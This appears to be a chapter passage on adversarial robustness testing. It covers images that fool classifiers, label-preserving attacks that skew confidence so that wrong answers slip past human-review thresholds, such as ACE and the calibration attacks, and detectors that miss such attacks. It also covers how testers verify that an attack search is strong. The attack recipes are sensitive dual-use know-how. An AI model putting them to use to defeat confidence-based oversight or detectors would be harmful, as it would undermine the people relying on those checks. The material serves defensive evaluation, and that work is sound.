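Hein and colleagues had used nearly the same construction under the name "adversarial noise". They made half of their starting images from uniform noise and half by shuffling the pixels of training images, then blurred them all and restored the contrast. They allowed changes of up to 0.3 and ran 200 steps of PGD. The noise images that they display show no structure like the training pictures, even after the search. These are the mean confidences of ordinarily trained networks:

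| Collection | Test images | Noise before the search | Noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

Testing with noise alone would have made the MNIST network look fairly safe. The search can raise confidence even more in a network trained on noise. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to give every class equal probability on noise, had a mean confidence of 0.100 before the search and 0.985 after it.

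Stutz and colleagues found that, with the smaller budget of 0.03, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 83.3% of distal images and an adversarially trained one accepted 75.0%. Training that lowers confidence on attacked images can reduce this share to zero.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet and two later ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. With the 2014 settings, AlexNet's median confidence was 90.81% for the pattern encoding and 25.89% for the pixel encoding, close to the original figures. When they enlarged the population and raised the number of queries per class from 8,000 to 50,000, the pixel encoding reached 99.91%, so its poor result in 2014 was due to too small a search.

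They also introduced a simpler attack, SPOOF, which starts from a black image. At each step it picks one colour value of one pixel, tries a random replacement and keeps it only if the probability of the target class rises. With 50,000 queries per class for every method, the median confidences were:

| Network | Pattern encoding | Pixel encoding | SPOOF | Pixels changed by SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
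| AlexNet | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

SPOOF produced images that were almost entirely black but still received confident labels. It was less effective on some classes, which lowered ResNet-50's mean confidence to 79.53% but doesn't show in the medians.

Gupta and colleagues also added a fooling class, and SPOOF still reached median confidences of 97% or more when they allowed it three times as many queries. But they retrained only the last layer of each network, and the pattern encoding still reached 83.97% confidence on AlexNet, compared with 11.7% when Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network. The frozen layers may account for much of the difference, so the experiment is weak evidence against full retraining as a defence.

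Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, used gradient ascent from uniform noise on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and stopped each search at a confidence of 0.9. The least robust networks reached that confidence with very little change to the noise. The squared distance between the starting noise and the finished image was close to 0 for these networks and about 600 for the most robust ones, compared with about 512 between two random images.

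They also estimated how many dimensions the confident images of a class occupy, with a measure called the participation ratio:

d = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the images along the j-th principal direction. If the images vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, d is 100. For an ordinary network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the region of high confidence fills nearly all of image space, which would explain why every photograph has an adversarial image close by. The method probably accounts for part of the figure, because the search starts from uniform noise, which varies equally in every direction, and moves too little to change that variation much. Still, the distances are short, so confident images do lie close to typical noise.

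Even the most robust networks had a d of about 250, and most of their confident images were unrecognisable. But one network, which labelled 71% of attacked test images correctly, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The fixed confidence of 0.9 is also hard for robust networks to reach, since their confidence is often only 0.6 to 0.7 on test images they label correctly. The 99% rule would set a lower threshold, which noise would pass earlier in the search.

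A search can also start from a photograph and destroy what people see in it. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual constraint, so that the change must be at least a given size while the network keeps its original label:

min over x′ of L(x′, y), such that ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε

On CIFAR-10, with ε set to 16, which is 32 times the usual ℓ2 budget, a ResNet-18 still gave the original label with a confidence of about 1. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on clean images to 8% on the altered images, although the 8% comes from only 12 answers. An adversarially trained network was just as vulnerable.

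The expected calibration error on these images was about 0 because Borji counts the original label as correct. A tester who keeps the original label after altering an image would record near-perfect calibration on images that people cannot recognise.

The classifiers in these recent papers date from 2024 or earlier. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, has the same weakness. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and raised the image's similarity score to 0.6, even for a caption of random letters. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes a search for a single image that matches many captions at once.

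Newer vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have been tested on blank and noisy images without an adversarial search. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72.6% of questions about an all-black image and 73.6% of questions about noise. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave models an "unknown" option. Under heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B never did. Both tests measure how often a model declines to answer, not its confidence, and an adversarial search could make either result worse.

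## Making images that change the confidence but not the label

An attacker can also search for changes to a photograph that alter the classifier's confidence but not its label. Accuracy stays the same, so any harm comes from the changed confidence. Suppose a classifier abstains and passes the photograph to a person when its confidence is below 0.8. It labels one photograph correctly at 0.95 and another wrongly at 0.60, so it answers on the first and a person checks the second. If the attacker swaps the two confidences, the person checks the correct label and the classifier answers with the wrong one.

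### The ACE attack

Galil and El-Yaniv published an attack of this kind in 2021 and called it ACE, for "attack on confidence estimation". It lowers the confidence where the label is right and raises it where the label is wrong. For an image x with true label y, the program works as follows:

1. Get the classifier's label for x.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence in that label, and keep only its sign, η, for each colour value.
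3. If the label is right, try x − εη, which should lower the confidence. If it is wrong, try x + εη, which should raise it.
4. Run the classifier on the new image. If the label is the same as before, return this image.
5. If the label has changed, multiply ε by a decay factor and go back to step 3, starting again from x.
6. If the label still changes after a set number of attempts, return x unaltered.

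Galil and El-Yaniv used a decay factor of 0.5 and up to 15 attempts. The cat-and-dog classifier from the earlier examples gives "cat" a probability of 0.88 for one photograph of a cat. Steps of 8/255 and 4/255 both flip the label to "dog". At 2/255 the label stays "cat" and the confidence falls to 0.69, so the program stops. With a decay factor of 0.9, it would have stopped at 3.1/255 on the tenth attempt, with a confidence of 0.53. Galil and El-Yaniv did not tune these settings, so their results probably understate what the attack can do.

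ACE can change an image less than an attack on the label has to, because it doesn't need to push the image across the decision boundary. It also does some damage as soon as the classifier becomes more confident in one wrong label than in a correct label on another image.

In the black-box version, the attacker takes the gradient from an ensemble of other networks and needs only labels from the classifier under attack. The white-box version uses the classifier's own gradient.

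### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted images averaged over all coverages. Two reference values make this number easier to read. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the error rate would be the same at every coverage, so the area would equal the overall error rate e. If every wrong label ranked above every right one, the error rate would be 1 up to a coverage of e and e/c at any larger coverage c. The area would then be

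e + ∫ₑ¹ (e/c) dc = e × (1 − ln e)

The table compares the measured areas with these two values.

| Network | No attack | Confidence unrelated to correctness | Worst possible | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.070 | 0.240 | 0.582 | 0.437 | 0.457 | 0.555 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.069 | 0.223 | 0.558 | 0.185 | 0.301 | 0.553 |
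| MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.638 | 0.237 | 0.318 | 0.625 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.067 | 0.229 | 0.566 | 0.210 | 0.360 | 0.522 |
| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.265 | 0.617 | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.572 |

Under the white-box attack, all five networks did much worse than if their confidence had been random. EfficientNetB0 came within 1% of the worst possible ranking. Almost all of the 20% of its labels with the highest confidence would have been wrong. The paper's introduction describes this result as about 20% of the most confident predictions being wrong, but an area of 0.553 is far too high for that to be correct.

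The black-box attack at 0.005 damaged ResNet50 far more than the other targets. The substitute ensemble consisted of ten ResNet50 networks, so its gradients were probably closer to ResNet50's than to those of the other targets.

An ε of 0.005 is about 1.3/255, and after the halvings the white-box attack changed each EfficientNetB0 image by an average of 0.65/255. An 8-bit image file stores pixel values in steps of 1/255, so rounding turns a change of between half a step and one and a half steps into one full step, and removes anything smaller. Rounding might therefore change the results at 0.005 somewhat. Galil and El-Yaniv also report damage at 0.0005, about an eighth of a step, so that attack works only if the attacker can feed unrounded values to the network.

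A larger ε is sometimes less harmful. Under the black-box attack, VGG16 had a higher error rate at coverages above 0.6 with an ε of 0.005 than with 0.05. Like the fast gradient sign method, ACE computes the gradient only once, which makes long steps unreliable. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest fixing this with an iterative version. A tester who uses the single-step version should try several values of ε and keep the most harmful result for each image.

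### Ensembles, dropout sampling and SelectiveNet

Averaging several networks gave some protection, but only against the smallest changes. These are the areas for ensembles of ResNet50 networks under white-box attack:

| Networks in the ensemble | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.177 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |

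Dropout sampling did little better. For MobileNetV2 with 30 passes per image, the area rose from 0.094 to 0.588 when ACE targeted the confidence score from dropout sampling, and to 0.623 when it targeted the ordinary softmax confidence. Attacking SelectiveNet's softmax confidence also did slightly more damage than attacking the output used to reject images. Anyone testing an alternative score should therefore attack both that score and the softmax confidence.

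The SelectiveNet tests used CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet. The version built on VGG16 accepted 77.8% of the images, and the attack raised its error rate on those from 0.67% to 8.29%. The effect is smaller than on ImageNet but close to the maximum possible. The network mislabels 6.46% of all the images, and accepting every one of them would give an error rate of 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%, so the attack got nearly all of them accepted. For the version built on ResNet18, the error rate rose from 0.12% to 7.96%, and the highest possible value was 7.98%.

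### An attacker without the true labels

ACE needs the true label of every image to decide which way to move the confidence. A tester has these labels, but an attacker may not. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this is a weakness for large-scale attacks, and suggest that the attacker could use the predictions of another accurate model instead. Some attackers might not care which labels are right, and would raise the confidence in one class and lower it in another.

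More recently, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, attacked four models that answer questions about images. They changed each colour value by at most 8/255 and kept an altered image only if the model's full answer was unchanged. An attacker without labels uses the model's own confidence as a guide, treating confident answers as right and lowering their confidence, and treating hesitant answers as wrong and raising theirs.

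They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. Before the attack, the median area was between 0.72 and 0.83. When the attack used the true labels, the median fell to 0.09 or less on all 12 combinations of model and question set. When it didn't, the area was between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two confidence scores on which they could run this version fairly. This version did much less damage, but wrong answers still had higher confidence than right ones more often than not.

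The method exploits what makes confidence useful, which is that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. If this is true 78% of the time, an attacker who completely reverses the order brings the figure down to 22% without knowing any of the correct answers. The attacker can learn more from the original ranking when that ranking is better.

### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, define four attacks by the pattern of confidence each produces. Let k be the class that the classifier predicts for the original image, and pₖ the probability it assigns to k. All four attacks must keep k as the label.

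- **Underconfidence** minimises pₖ − max over j ≠ k of pⱼ, which is the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up.
- **Overconfidence** minimises 1 − pₖ.
- **Maximum miscalibration** uses the underconfidence attack where the label is right and the overconfidence attack where it is wrong. It has the same aim as ACE.
- **Random confidence** draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each image, where K is the number of classes, and moves the confidence towards it. The resulting values look less extreme but mean almost nothing.

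The main version builds on the Square Attack, the random search that needs only the classifier's outputs. The program leaves out the vertical stripes with which that search normally starts, because they tend to flip the label. It then keeps a random square only if the objective improves and the label stays the same. It stops when the objective falls below 0.01 or after 1,000 steps. Obadinma and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each collection with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, which is about 13/255 and so well above the usual 8/255. These are their results on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 88.1% and a vision transformer with an accuracy of 93.5%:

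| Attack | ResNet-50: ECE | Mean confidence | Average queries | Transformer: ECE | Mean confidence | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.916 | – | 0.064 | 0.882 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 0.465 | 74 | 0.572 | 0.404 | 119 |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 0.996 | 16 | 0.043 | 0.974 | 525 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 0.502 | 73 | 0.616 | 0.431 | 105 |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 0.514 | 69 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 106 |

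Results were similar on a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes, where the maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 0.019 to 0.419 with an average of 142 queries per image.

### The highest possible calibration error

If an attack can't change any labels, there is a limit to how large it can make the expected calibration error. Averaging within bins can only cancel gaps, never enlarge them, so the ECE is at most the average gap between outcome and confidence over single images:

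ECE ≤ (1/n) × Σᵢ |cᵢ − pᵢ|

Here cᵢ is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, and pᵢ is the confidence. For a wrong label, the gap is largest when the confidence is 1, and it is then 1. For a right label, the gap is largest when the confidence is as low as possible. The top probability can't fall below 1/K, because the K probabilities add up to 1 and the top one is at least their average. The largest gap is therefore 1 − 1/K. If the classifier has accuracy q, the limit is

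q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, q is 0.881 and K is 100, so the ceiling is 0.991. With two classes and the same accuracy, the ceiling would be 0.56, so a tester can't compare attacked ECEs across tasks without accounting for K.

The maximum miscalibration attack reached an ECE of 0.606, well below the ceiling. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of steps, but they also found that the ECE starts to level off at about 500 steps and rises little more by 5,000. The objective is probably a larger cause. The underconfidence attack only narrows the gap between the top two classes, and it stops when they are nearly tied. That can happen at 0.5 each, although the confidence could in principle fall to 0.01. If every right label ended at 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, the ECE would be 0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119, or 0.56, which is close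 to the measured value. An attack that minimised pₖ itself might get nearer to the ceiling.

### Why overconfidence barely raises the calibration error

The overconfidence attack raised the ResNet-50's mean confidence to 0.996, but its ECE rose only to 0.124. The ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so when every confidence is close to 1, it roughly equals the error rate, which is about 12% here. Raising the confidence further would barely increase the ECE. The same attack would produce a higher ECE on a less accurate network.

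For the vision transformer, the attack reduced the ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. The network's mean confidence on clean images was 0.882, below its accuracy of 0.935, and the attack raised it to 0.974, which is closer to the accuracy. The mistakes still became more dangerous, because with a mean that high, few predictions can have confidence low enough to warn of a mistake.

Raising confidence is also harder than lowering it. Obadinma and colleagues took images on which the ResNet-50 had a confidence of about 0.90 and tried to change that confidence by 0.10. Lowering it took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it took 36.5. For the vision transformer, the figures were 20 and 884. The shape of the softmax function explains part of the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 requires shrinking the gap between the logits by 0.8, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 requires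 widening the gap by 2.4.

The query counts for overconfidence in the main results don't reflect this difficulty. The median for the ResNet-50 was a single query because the classifier was already at least 99% confident on most images, so the program stopped immediately.

### Whether detectors notice

Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on the attacked images. Local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance detect unusual patterns in the network's internal activations, and SpectralDefense analyses the image's frequencies. The table gives each detector's area under the ROC curve for telling attacked CIFAR-100 images from clean ones. The first column of results is for the ordinary Square Attack, which changes the predicted label.

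| Detector | Label flip | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.901 | 0.542 | 0.639 | 0.545 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.998 | 0.902 | 0.781 | 0.894 |
| SpectralDefense | 1.000 | 0.705 | 0.523 | 0.716 |

SpectralDefense went from perfect detection to little better than guessing on the overconfidence attack. Part of that drop is probably because an attack that stops after one query leaves little to detect.

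Obadinma and colleagues also used projected gradient descent to build white-box versions of their attacks, and at least one of these was detectable. On traffic signs, SpectralDefense distinguished images made by the white-box maximum miscalibration attack from clean ones with an area under the curve of 0.990, almost the same as the 0.994 for label flips.

The white-box versions were mostly weaker than the black-box ones, although they had access to more information. On CIFAR-100, white-box maximum miscalibration raised the ResNet-50's ECE to only 0.187, compared with 0.606 for the black-box search. Strong gradient steps tend to flip the label, so the program randomly discards most of each underconfidence update, and it runs for only ten steps. An attacker with full access could run the black-box search instead, so the lower figure does not measure the worst case. *The Confidence Trap* (2026)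 applies label-preserving attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. It also reports that even minimal gradient-based changes often flip the label, so such attacks need their own search methods.

 

### Four directions for one attack

Emde and colleagues put the possible aims into one formula:

max over δ of η × L(f(x + δ), ω), such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the label stays the same

L is the usual loss, −ln of the probability that the network f gives to class ω. The attacker chooses ω to be either the correct class y or the predicted class ŷ, and sets η to +1 to lower that class's probability or −1 to raise it. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent for up to 100 steps, stopping when a step would change the label.

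The choice between y and ŷ matters only when the label is wrong, because otherwise they are the same class. Lowering the probability of the correct class tends to raise confidence in the wrong label, so (+1, y) has the same aim as ACE. Raising the probability of the correct class lowers confidence in the wrong label, so (−1, y) makes confidence a better guide to which labels are right.

The table shows the calibration error in per cent, measured with equal-count bins. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

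| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Lower the correct class (+1, y) | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise the correct class (−1, y) | 2.49 | 21.84 | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Lower the predicted class (+1, ŷ) | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |
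| Raise the predicted class (−1, ŷ) | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |

The most damaging attack on the ordinary ImageNet network, a ResNet50, was the one that lowers confidence in the correct class. A larger budget of 3/255 gave much the same error, 46.92%, so the budget did not limit the attack. The rule that ends the search when a step would flip the label may have limited it.

Adversarial training limited the worst error on ImageNet to 13.54%, up from 9.03% before the attack. A different attack produced this result, and a tester who had run only the ACE-like version would have recorded 11.62%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a higher error before any attack than the ordinary network had under the worst one, so looking only at the increase would make the adversarially trained network look better than it is.

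### When an attack improves the score

In three of the ImageNet results, the attack lowered the error. Raising confidence in the correct class reduced the error to 1.06% for the ordinary network and 7.36% for the adversarially trained one, and raising confidence in the predicted class reduced it to 0.91% for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network was probably underconfident on clean images, since lowering its confidence increased the error and raising its confidence nearly removed it.

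An attack can lower a classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) and still make the classifier less safe. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly with a confidence of 0.75 and the other 20 wrongly with a confidence of 0.55. Its ECE is 0.31, but rejecting every prediction with a confidence below 0.7 removes all the mistakes. An attacker then raises all 100 confidences to 0.80. The ECE falls to 0 because the confidence now matches the 80% accuracy, but all 20 mistakes pass the threshold.

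A high calibration error can also understate the danger. Raising the confidence in the predicted class gave the ordinary ImageNet network an error of 23.72%, only half the highest figure in the table. But a standard ResNet50 mislabels almost exactly that share of images, which suggests that nearly every label, right or wrong, had a confidence close to 1, and that no threshold would be of much use.

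A tester can avoid these problems by running two searches on every image, one for the lowest confidence that keeps the label and one for the highest. Khanmohammadi and colleagues search in both directions and save each result as an 8-bit image before checking that the label is unchanged. The tester can use the two confidence values and the true labels to calculate the effect of underconfidence, overconfidence and maximum miscalibration. The tester can also count how many right labels the attacker can push below the threshold τ and how many wrong labels the attacker can lift above it, neither of which the ECE includes.

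### Who could gain

Galil and El-Yaniv describe a company that lends to the applicants for whom its model most confidently predicts repayment. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the company raises the model's confidence in applicants who will default. The company may monitor the model's accuracy and use a service that screens for adversarial inputs, but the attack doesn't change the accuracy, and its changes to the inputs are smaller than those needed to flip a label.

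Emde and colleagues extend the example to the price of credit. If the model underestimates the risk, the lender suffers unexpected defaults, and if it overestimates the risk, the lender charges too much and loses customers. They also describe an attacker who wants the damage to be noticed so that the system is taken out of service. This can work because operators of safety-critical systems often monitor calibration and may withdraw a model whose calibration looks abnormal.

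Other attackers might target the people or programs that act on the confidence, as in the threat model of *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). Obadinma and colleagues point out that an underconfidence attack could give experts too many cases to review, and that an overconfident mistake could keep a self-driving car from braking before a stop sign. In one test by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, half the answers to a set of questions were right, so accepting every answer would have given 50% accuracy. The attack cut accuracy among the accepted answers from 74.4% to 18.2%.

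These attacks are harder to hide than the lending example implies. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) says the labels stay the same so that a user would not notice, but that works only if the user watches nothing except overall accuracy. A lender would eventually see more defaults among the loans it had approved. An operator could notice many of the attacks sooner, without any true labels, by logging the confidences. For example, maximum miscalibration cut the ResNet-50's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.916 to 0.502. An attacker who altered only a few chosen images would barely change that average.

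## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A low thresholded robust error may mean that the permitted changes produce few confident mistakes, or that they produce many and the search missed them. Failing to find a confident mistake doesn't prove that none exists, so the measured error is a lower bound on the true one. A tester therefore has to look for faults in the search before trusting a low number.

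### Why a search misses confident mistakes

One cause is a saturated softmax. The cat-and-dog classifier from the earlier examples gives one photograph of a cat a score z of 2.0. Suppose someone multiplies all its logits by 100, which is the same as setting the temperature to 0.01. No label changes, so an attacker still needs only a little over 3.3/255 to turn the photograph into a "dog". But z is now 200, and the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradients of the usual objectives are proportional to this probability, so they vanish too. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then has no direction to move in, and the tester records no mistake. Yet the classifier has become more dangerous, because at 3.5/255 it labels the photograph "dog" with a confidence of 0.99998, compared with 0.53 before.

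Saturation is easy to spot in a log of the search because the gradient is exactly zero and the loss stays flat from the first step. Black-box searches that rely on probabilities also stall, since every trial image gets a confidence of 1. The tester can attack the logits instead, or divide them by a large temperature during the search and then measure confidence at the classifier's own temperature.

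Saturation is one form of gradient masking, in which the gradients don't lead an attacker to mistakes that are close by. Gradients can also be masked by a step with no useful slope. For example, if a defence rounds each colour value to one of eight levels before classifying the image, the gradient through the rounding function is zero because the function is flat between its jumps. Random steps make the gradient different on every pass. A gradient can also be large but misleading. According to Carlini and colleagues, a weak version of adversarial training can produce such gradients around each training image and so defeat the fast gradient sign method.

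Each form needs its own workaround:

- For a rounding or denoising step, the attacker runs the step exactly on the forward pass but treats its slope as 1 when computing gradients. This works because the step's output is close to its input.
- For a random step, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws. Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the random numbers first. If the attack fails even then, the fault is probably in the attack.
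- For misleading gradients, the attacker can start from other points, use a black-box search or borrow adversarial images made on a similar network.

An attack with too few steps can also miss some of a network's mistakes, and the number of steps needed depends on the network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran AutoAttack with 40 steps instead of 100 and left out one of its four attacks, yet its accuracies were only about 0.5% above those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Stutz and colleagues, however, needed up to 1,000 steps against a network they had trained to report low confidence on attacked images, though 200 were enough against ordinary adversarial training.

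The last common cause is an objective that doesn't match the rule for abstaining. An attack with this problem flips many labels but gets few of the images past the threshold. A good classifier would produce the same pattern, so the tester has to repeat the search with an objective that raises the confidence in a wrong label, or whatever other score the classifier uses to decide when to abstain.

### Raising the budget until every image fails

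Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the perturbation budget ε and extending the plot until the rate reaches 100%. The curve should never fall, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. If it falls or levels off before 100%, the attack is failing to find adversarial images that exist.

Some points on the curve are known in advance. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier that must always answer can do better than guessing. A classifier with a threshold can rightly abstain on the grey image, so its thresholded robust error may still be low at 0.5. But at a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the photograph with any valid image, including a clean photograph of another class that the classifier labels with high confidence, so the error must be 100%. If the measured error is lower,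 the tester can start the search from such a photograph to confirm that the search was the problem.

Stutz and colleagues raised the budget on SVHN from 0.03 to 0.06. The error rose from 56.0% to 88.4% for an ordinary adversarially trained network and from 39.1% to 53.1% for their own. Error should rise with the budget, as it did for both networks, but 53.1% is far from 100%, and a tester would want to see results at larger budgets.

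A published claim can fail this check. Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their detector missed at most 5% of attacked MNIST digits at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. Tramèr points out that the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class is much smaller than that. An attacker with this budget could usually replace the image with that other digit, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

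### Comparing black-box and white-box attacks

An attacker who has the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should find at least as many confident mistakes. If the Square Attack does better than PGD, the gradients are probably masked.

Testers should compare the attacks image by image, because averages can hide a problem. Suppose PGD breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100, and the Square Attack breaks images 51 to 70. PGD has the higher success rate, 50% to 20%, but it missed all 20 images that the weaker attack broke. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images when the gradients are sound, and suggest checking whether they have anything in common. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports the comparison using averages. Of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the Square Attack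 left the defended networks with the highest accuracy, as expected.

Some black-box attacks use only the predicted label, so saturated probabilities don't affect them. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels and moves along the decision boundary towards the original photograph. The classifier has low confidence in the resulting image because it lies at the boundary. The attack is still a good test for masking, and a tester can start from that image and search for one with higher confidence.

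Two comparisons that take less work are also worth making. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If any of these changes causes a mistake that the gradient search missed, the search needs improving. They also suggest attacking a similar network without the defence until it gives a wrong label with high confidence, then showing the resulting image to the defended network.

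The attack program may have a bug, so the tester should run it on a network that is known to be weak. Stutz and colleagues' attacks produced an error rate of 99.9% on an ordinarily trained SVHN network, so a simple bug can't explain the lower error rates they found elsewhere.

### Adding steps and restarts

To check whether a search has run long enough, testers usually double the number of steps, then double it again if the error rises. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. One defence required a million gradient steps. The researchers see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

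The 2026 paper on activation amplification reports that accuracy was always lower under 100 steps of PGD than under 20. A longer search should be stronger, so this is expected, but it doesn't show that 100 steps were enough, because 200 might lower accuracy further.

A tester can also measure convergence on a single image. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, an open-source testing program, uses a quantity called the first-order stationarity condition. For an ℓ∞ budget it is

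c = ε × ‖g‖₁ − δ · g

where δ is the current change, g is the gradient of the objective there, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of its components. The first term is the largest value that δ · g could take within the budget. If c is zero, no small permitted move would improve the objective at the rate that the gradient indicates. If c is large, the search stopped too early or has been going back and forth. But c is also zero when g is zero, so a saturated classifier passes this test perfectly. The tester has to check the size of the gradient as well.

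Even a search that has converged may have missed most of the mistakes. Suppose that doubling the number of steps raises the error only from 20.0% to 20.4%. The attack passes the doubling test, but runs from other starting points might still find confident mistakes on many more images. A search for higher confidence can get stuck at a low local maximum, and extra steps don't help it reach another one.

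Restarts from different points address this problem, and Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more random starts work well. To judge whether there have been enough, the tester can count the images that only one restart broke. Dividing that count by the number of restarts gives a standard statistical estimate of how many new images the next restart will break. If ten random restarts break 200 images, including 30 that only one restart broke, an eleventh should break about three more. If there are hardly any images that only one restart broke, more restarts of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the tester should try a different attack.

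### Taking the worst result for each image

Let w be 1 if attack a produces a confident mistake on image i, and 0 otherwise. With n images, the error from the strongest single attack can never exceed the error from the worst result for each image:

max over a of [(1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢₐ] ≤ (1/n) × Σᵢ [max over a of wᵢₐ]

The two sides are equal only if one attack breaks every image that any other attack breaks. Carlini and colleagues say the two sides are often very close in practice.

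On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues found that the two were close for one network but not for another. They used seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. The table gives thresholded robust errors, counting each restart as a separate run.

| Network | Worst per image | Best run | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 56.0% | 52.1% | 52.0% | 51.9% | 51.6% | 51.4% |
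| Trained for low confidence on attacked images | 39.1% | 23.6% | 13.7% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 12.5% |

For the ordinary adversarially trained network, almost any good run would have led to the right answer. The best run found about 93% of the known mistakes, and the next four found nearly as many.

For the other network, the best run found only about 60% of the known mistakes. This run used PGD-Conf, the search that raises the probability of the most likely wrong class, and started from the unaltered photograph. A tester who used only the second-best run would have reported an error of 13.7%, about a third of the worst-case figure. Different runs also found mistakes on different images, since otherwise the combined error would have been no higher than the best run's 23.6%.

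A weak attack therefore makes the comparison between the networks unfair. Judged by the best single run, the network trained for low confidence has less than half the error of the other. Judged by the worst result for each image, it is still better, but its error is about 70% of the other's (39.1% against 56.0%). Both figures are lower bounds, and the 39.1% is probably the looser one, because the 84 restarts gave such different results on that network that an 85th would likely find more mistakes.

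Stutz and colleagues conclude that their network is harder to "crack". That is useful if something limits the attacker's attempts, such as an online service's cap on queries. It does little against an attacker who has the network's weights and can run the whole suite of attacks overnight.

Carlini and colleagues warn against applying their checklist mechanically, because some completely ineffective defences would probably pass every item and some of the strongest known defences fail at least one. They expect a tester to ask why existing attacks might fail on the particular classifier, and to design an attack that would succeed.

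### The record of detection claims

Many researchers have claimed that a program can recognise and reject adversarial images, and others have refuted a large share of these claims. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner reviewed ten detection methods and bypassed them all. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen more recent defences, some of them detectors, and broke those too. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted over thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

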